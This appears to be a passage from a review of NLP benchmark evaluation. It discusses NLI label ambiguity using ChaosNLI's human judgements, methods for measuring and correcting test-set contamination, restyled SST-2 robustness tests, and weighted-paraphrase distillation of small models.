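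Larger models generally beat smaller ones, so the tests could still distinguish between them. The exception was αNLI, where Llama 70B already scored about 85% and the 405B model did no better. To see whether the tests are also useful during training, the researchers pretrained an 8B and a 70B model of their own on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The 70B model began to improve on ANLI and αNLI after 250 billion tokens and outperformed the fine-tuned BERT after 500 billion. The 8B model never rose above chance on SNLI, MNLI or HANS.

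A rank correlation measures how steadily accuracy rose, and equals 1 if every checkpoint beats the one before it. On SNLI it was 0.64 for the 70B model and 0.05 for the 8B model, so a developer of small models would learn almost nothing from comparing neighbouring checkpoints on this dataset.

### One hundred labels for each pair

Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the MNLI pairs that Llama 405B got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. In one pair, the premise is "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit" and the hypothesis is "Annexing Cuba is a great idea". MNLI's label is contradiction, but the model's answer was neutral. Of 100 people who judged the pair, 69 chose contradiction and 31 chose neutral. In another pair, about working on two political campaigns, 66 of the 100 people chose the model's answer and only 32 chose MNLI's label.

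Forty errors are a small sample. Even if the researchers drew them at random, as many as 7% of the model's errors could still be clear mistakes.

The human judgements come from ChaosNLI, which Yixin Nie and colleagues released in 2020. It has 100 new labels for each of about 1,500 SNLI pairs, 1,500 MNLI pairs and 1,500 αNLI questions. The most common new label differs from the original for 32% of the MNLI pairs, 25% of the SNLI pairs and 11% of the αNLI questions. A model that always gave the most common new label would therefore score only 68% on these MNLI pairs under the original labels.

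The table shows accuracy on ChaosNLI's pairs under both sets of labels. The last row follows from the percentages above.

| Model | MNLI, original labels | MNLI, majority labels | SNLI, original labels | SNLI, majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5 | 51.0 | 55.3 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7 | 67.5 | 60.4 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0 | 69.7 | 64.6 | 67.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2 | 67.0 | 64.9 | 67.8 |
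| Always the majority's answer | 68 | 100 | 75 | 100 |

Under the original MNLI labels, a perfect predictor of majority opinion would score 68, only 4 points above Llama 405B. To score higher, a model has to reproduce some labels that most people would not choose. But Llama 405B can still improve, because it disagrees with the majority on 30% of the pairs.

The choice of labels also affects comparisons between models. Llama 405B leads the 70B model on MNLI by 6.4 points under the original labels and by 2.1 under the majority labels. On SNLI, switching to the majority labels widens its lead from 4.2 points to 8.8.

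These pairs are more contentious than most. All the models score far lower on them than the best models do on MNLI as a whole, so it would be wrong to conclude that a third of MNLI's labels are mistaken. But contested pairs account for a large share of the errors strong models still make, and a lead of a point or two near the top of MNLI may mean only that a model's answers match the habits of MNLI's workers more closely. Fine-tuning on MNLI teaches those habits, which may be one reason a fine-tuned RoBERTa Large scored 8 points higher on MNLI than a prompted GPT-4o-mini in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*.

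One alternative is to drop the single correct label and compare the model's probabilities with the shares of people who chose each answer. Madaan and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For human shares P and model probabilities Q,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

Here KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(k) · log₂[P(k) / M(k)], summed over the labels k. The result is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they have no label in common. For the Cuba pair, a model that puts 69% on contradiction and 31% on neutral has a divergence of 0. A model that puts 100% on contradiction has a divergence of about 0.18, although both models would give the same answer.

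By this measure, larger models were closer to people than smaller ones, and models moved closer during training. The ChaosNLI paper had found no such benefit from size in the models of 2020. All the models were still much further from the human distribution than a second group of people was. Llama 405B's accuracy was near its maximum where people agreed and fell as their disagreement grew.

### Measuring contamination

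High scores on old public datasets could simply come from contamination. Madaan and colleagues checked for it by comparing the tests with the pretraining data of the two models they had trained themselves. For each test item, they calculated the share of its tokens that belong to a sequence of eight tokens also found in the pretraining data. If an item has 40 tokens and 10 of them lie in such a sequence, its overlap is 25%. They then set a threshold, counted every item above it as contaminated and calculated

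estimated performance gain = accuracy on all items − accuracy on items below the threshold

The researchers tried many overlap thresholds and found almost no gain in accuracy from overlap with the pretraining data. HANS had little or no overlap, as expected of sentences made from templates. Large parts of SNLI, MNLI and αNLI overlapped, but this did not raise accuracy. Almost every ANLI item shared at least one sequence with the pretraining data. The estimated gain for ANLI jumped at the lowest threshold, but so few items remained below it that the researchers considered the figure unreliable.

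The overlap probably came from the premises, which the dataset makers took from public sources. Seeing a caption on the web does not teach a model whether an invented hypothesis follows from it. The method is also better suited to finding premises than hypotheses, because most entailed hypotheses in SNLI have seven words or fewer, barely enough for one eight-token sequence.

Madaan and colleagues conclude that contamination does not explain high NLI scores. Their evidence is good for the two models they trained, but the high scores came from the released Llama and Mistral models, which were trained on other data. The 8B model in the overlap test still scored at chance on three of the five datasets.

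Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, went beyond finding overlap and measured its effect directly by controlling which answers a model saw. In each of 2,048 new tasks, the model must choose one of four values to complete a database query or a short Python program. Nothing in the task reveals the right value, so a model that has not seen the answer can only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model, one on the answers to each half of the tasks, and compared them on the same tasks.

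Including the test answers in the training data raised accuracy from about 25% to between 28% and 36%, a gain of 3.2 to 10.7 points depending on the model and programming language. The gains were still 3.2 to 10.3 points on reworded tasks and 2.8 to 5.6 points on tasks with a changed structure. Each answer appeared 64 times in training, so a single accidental copy of a test would probably raise accuracy less.

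Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained models of up to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with varying numbers of copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models with up to 10 copies but jumped to the maximum with about 100. Rewording the problems brought the scores back to almost zero.

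The two studies disagree about rewording, perhaps because Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce a worked solution that could run to hundreds of tokens, whereas Singh's had to reproduce one short value. A sentiment or NLI label is also short, so contamination of SST-2 or SNLI might survive rewording too. Neither study used these datasets, though earlier experiments that Schaeffer and colleagues list did plant SST-2 and SQuAD in training data. Contamination also has less room to raise scores on an easier test, since a model that would score 90% on SST-2 without it can gain at most 10 points.

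Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, show that comparing a model's score on all items with its score on the clean ones is misleading when contaminated items are harder or easier than the rest. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, of which a model can answer 90%, and 50 hard ones, of which it can answer 50%. Its true score is 70%. If it has memorised the answers to 30 of the hard questions, it scores 85%. Removing those 30 leaves 55 correct answers out of 70, or 79%, which is still too high because most of the hard questions are gone.

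Their remedy keeps every item but estimates what the model would have done without contamination:

corrected score = average of [p · c + (1 − p) · y]

For each item, p is the probability that it is contaminated, c is the probability that an uncontaminated model would answer it correctly, and y is 1 if the tested model answered correctly and 0 if not. In the example, p is 1 and c is 0.5 for the 30 memorised questions, and the corrected score is 70%.

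To estimate p, a developer plants some test items in the training data and observes how the model treats them. About ten planted items were enough to calibrate a simple detector. The detectors barely beat chance on items that occurred only once in training, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.56, but were almost perfect on items repeated 64 or 256 times. Only the developer can use this method, because it requires control of the training data.

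### SST-2 in archaic English

Some researchers test large language models by changing the style of an old dataset, hoping to create text that was not in the models' training data. DecodingTrust, a collection of tests from 2023, includes restyled sentences from SST-2. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that has assessed more than 50 language models. Its only OOD test uses these restyled sentences and measures accuracy.

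The sentences come in ten altered versions. Two replace individual words, one with misspellings and one with Shakespearean vocabulary. The other eight are paraphrases in the style of the Bible, Romantic poetry, Shakespeare or a tweet. The paraphrasing program produces two versions in each style, one by always picking the most probable next word and one by sometimes picking a less probable word. The test has 9,592 sentences, exactly eleven times the 872 in SST-2's development set, so the total apparently includes the originals.

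The paraphrases sometimes change the meaning. One original calls a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". The freer Shakespearean version reads "'tis a soberly sad look on young women", which a reader might well take as criticism. The cautious Romantic version refers to the film's view of young ladies but omits "refreshingly serious". The test keeps the original label, so a model that labels either sentence negative gets no credit. This is only one example, and human labels for the restyled text would show how often the meaning changes.

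Archaic English is also probably not out-of-distribution for these models, because the Bible and Shakespeare's plays are widely available on the web. The combination of an old style with a film review is new, but SST-2's original sentences are public. Deniz and colleagues report that some open models match or beat proprietary ones on this test. The score does not subtract accuracy on the original sentences, so a model could score higher just by being better at sentiment analysis.

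The same platform includes altered reading comprehension data. FaithEval, one of its tests for invented answers, draws on SQuAD, NewsQA, SearchQA and other datasets. Its 4,992 questions come with passages that lack the answer, contradict each other or state something false, such as that wood is magnetic. A model should respond, respectively, by saying that the answer is unknown, reporting the conflict or following the false passage. FaithEval uses the older datasets as source material, and no longer to test whether a model trained on one performs well on another.

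### Distilled small models in 2026

The original train-and-test design is now used mainly in research on small models, where researchers still choose the task data themselves. In a study of distillation, for example, Kannangara and Dutta observed that small student models fall further behind their teachers on OOD data than on familiar data, and looked for a way to transfer more of the teacher's robustness. Their students were a DeBERTa with 71 million parameters and a Qwen2.5 with 494 million. They distilled each from a larger model of the same family on MNLI, SQuAD v2, SST-2 or a set of news sentences with labelled names, then ran two OOD tests per task.

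For their method of weighted paraphrases, GPT-4.1-mini first writes five new versions of every training example. The teacher answers all six versions, and D is the average disagreement between pairs of its answers. Each example then gets the weight

w = exp(−D / τ)

where τ controls how strongly disagreement counts. With τ at 1, an example has a weight of 1 if the teacher's answers all agree and 0.61 if D is 0.5. The reasoning is that a teacher whose answer changes with the wording is probably relying on a shortcut, so the student should learn less from it.

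The method had the best score of the six methods on 15 of the 16 OOD tests. Compared with standard distillation, it gained an average of 4.3 points in NLI and 14.9 in reading comprehension. Most of this gain came from the paraphrases, since using them with equal weights already gained 2.6 points in NLI and 14.5 in reading comprehension. The weighting could add little more because the weights were nearly equal. Kannangara and Dutta report an effective sample size of at least 95%, which implies that the weights' standard deviation was no more than about 23% of their average.

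A teacher can also answer consistently because it relies on a shortcut. If it treats every negated hypothesis as a contradiction, and the paraphrases keep the negation, its answers will agree and the example will get full weight. Kannangara and Dutta prove that their weighting reduces the influence of shortcuts, but the proof assumes that shortcuts make the teacher's answers vary at random around the right ones. That assumption excludes systematic biases in a dataset, such as the annotation artifacts in MNLI.
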